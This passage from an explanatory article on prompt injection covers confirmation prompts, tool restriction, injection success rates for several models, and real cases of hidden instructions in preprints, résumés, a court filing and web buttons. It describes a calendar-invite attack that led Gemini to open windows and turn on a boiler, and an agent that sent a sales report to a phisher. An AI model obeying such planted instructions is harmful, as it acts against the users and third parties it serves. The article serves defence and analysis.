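Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions protects against every kind of hidden instruction, if the user reads each request. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 1,000 comes from an attack, the user will see a bad request about every 25 days, after approving 999 harmless ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Seip and colleagues designed SA-CUA partly to avoid approval requests. A system with CaMeL's records could ask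 only when a sensitive action depends on an untrusted value, which would make the requests rarer and more informative.

The confirmation should also name the specific action. In August 2025, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, researchers hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations that took effect only when the user typed a word such as "thanks". Gemini then opened windows and turned on a boiler in a real apartment. A system that took any friendly reply as consent would not have stopped this. Before the researchers published, Google introduced confirmations for sensitive actions, restrictions on links, and classifiers for injected instructions.

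Some hidden messages can only be read with a decoding program, so one defence is to limit which programs an agent can run. The agent can commit in advance to the tools its task requires, and the system then switches off the others. An assistant that only has to describe a photograph doesn't need to run Python, so a message in the image's lowest bits stays undecoded. When a task does require code, the service can run it in isolation, without network access, and treat the output as no more trustworthy than the original image.

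### How often attacks succeed on current models

Developers have also trained the models themselves to resist injections, and the published success rates have fallen fast. They are hard to compare because they count different things. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had an independent chance of 17.8%, about 98% of attackers would have succeeded within 20 attempts:

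1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

The actual success rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, so some attacks must have failed every time. With safeguards, the rate was still 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | Individual attacks, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% alone, 1.4% with safeguards |
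| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Any success within 200 attempts | 78.6% alone, 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Attacks in Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |

The 1.4% that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.5 in its account of its browser defences does not show that the model is forty times as robust as Opus 4.6. The rate per attack can be low even when the attacker breaks into every environment. If one attack in a hundred succeeded in each environment, the rate per attack would be 1%.

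The figures for Opus 5 come from Anthropic's system card, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Its rate of 2.0% on the test by Gray Swan, a security company, compares with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Seip and colleagues ran a small outside test of ten attacks they considered hard. Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to a phisher whose address resembled a colleague's. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)).

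OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate per query fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that such calculations overestimate the attacker's chances. However, OpenAI's attacker is a program of the kind the company uses in training, so a person with a new idea might do better.

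None of the figures in the table separately measures the effect of instructions hidden in pictures. Tests on graphical interfaces come closest, since those agents work from what is on the screen. OpenAI's separate image tests instead measure whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that combine text and pictures.

Training may not solve the problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current class of language models. A success rate of 0.21% is consistent with that judgement, but it makes attacks much harder, and the remaining failures are easier to contain if the agent can't do much.

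### Hidden instructions outside the laboratory

People have already used hidden instructions in practice, mostly to influence a judgement. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found preprints by researchers at 14 institutions with hidden text telling AI reviewers to write positive reviews, according to Search Engine Journal. A later analysis counted 18 such manuscripts.

A 2026 study of 196,682 résumés found hidden injections in about 1% of them, or roughly 2,000. More than 90% of these contained only blocks of keywords meant to make the applicant look suitable, which leaves fewer than about 200 with an actual instruction.

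In July 2026, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion containing a message in white three-point type that told any AI model processing it to agree with the filing. The judge noticed unusual white space while reading a paper copy and sanctioned him in August, although the court had not been misled.

Other attempts were commercial. Microsoft found 31 companies that used their "Summarize with AI" buttons to also tell the user's assistant to remember them as a trusted source. Injections are rare on the open web. Seip and colleagues cite a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, or about one per 78,000 addresses.

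Researchers at the University of Turin gave ChatGPT and Gemini 100 real papers containing hidden instructions, and instructions to write a positive review worked more than 98% of the time. They published the results in July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

CaMeL would do little to stop a hidden instruction from producing a flattering review, because writing a false description requires no forbidden action. For résumés, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend having a separate model process each one. A hidden instruction can then improve the assessment of the applicant who wrote it but can't lower a rival's.

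The preprint authors, job applicants, plaintiff and companies put their instructions in document text or in the links behind buttons, so none of these confirmed cases involved image steganography. The image attacks that Trail of Bits carried out on commercial products were demonstrations. Real malware has taken commands from meme images, but a conventional program extracted them, not an AI model. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody is hiding instructions for AI models in images, because an instruction in the pixels doesn't leave gaps on a printed page or show up in a text search, as white text does. Still, white text is easy to add and requires no knowledge of the target model, so most people who want to influence an AI system have had little reason to try anything harder.
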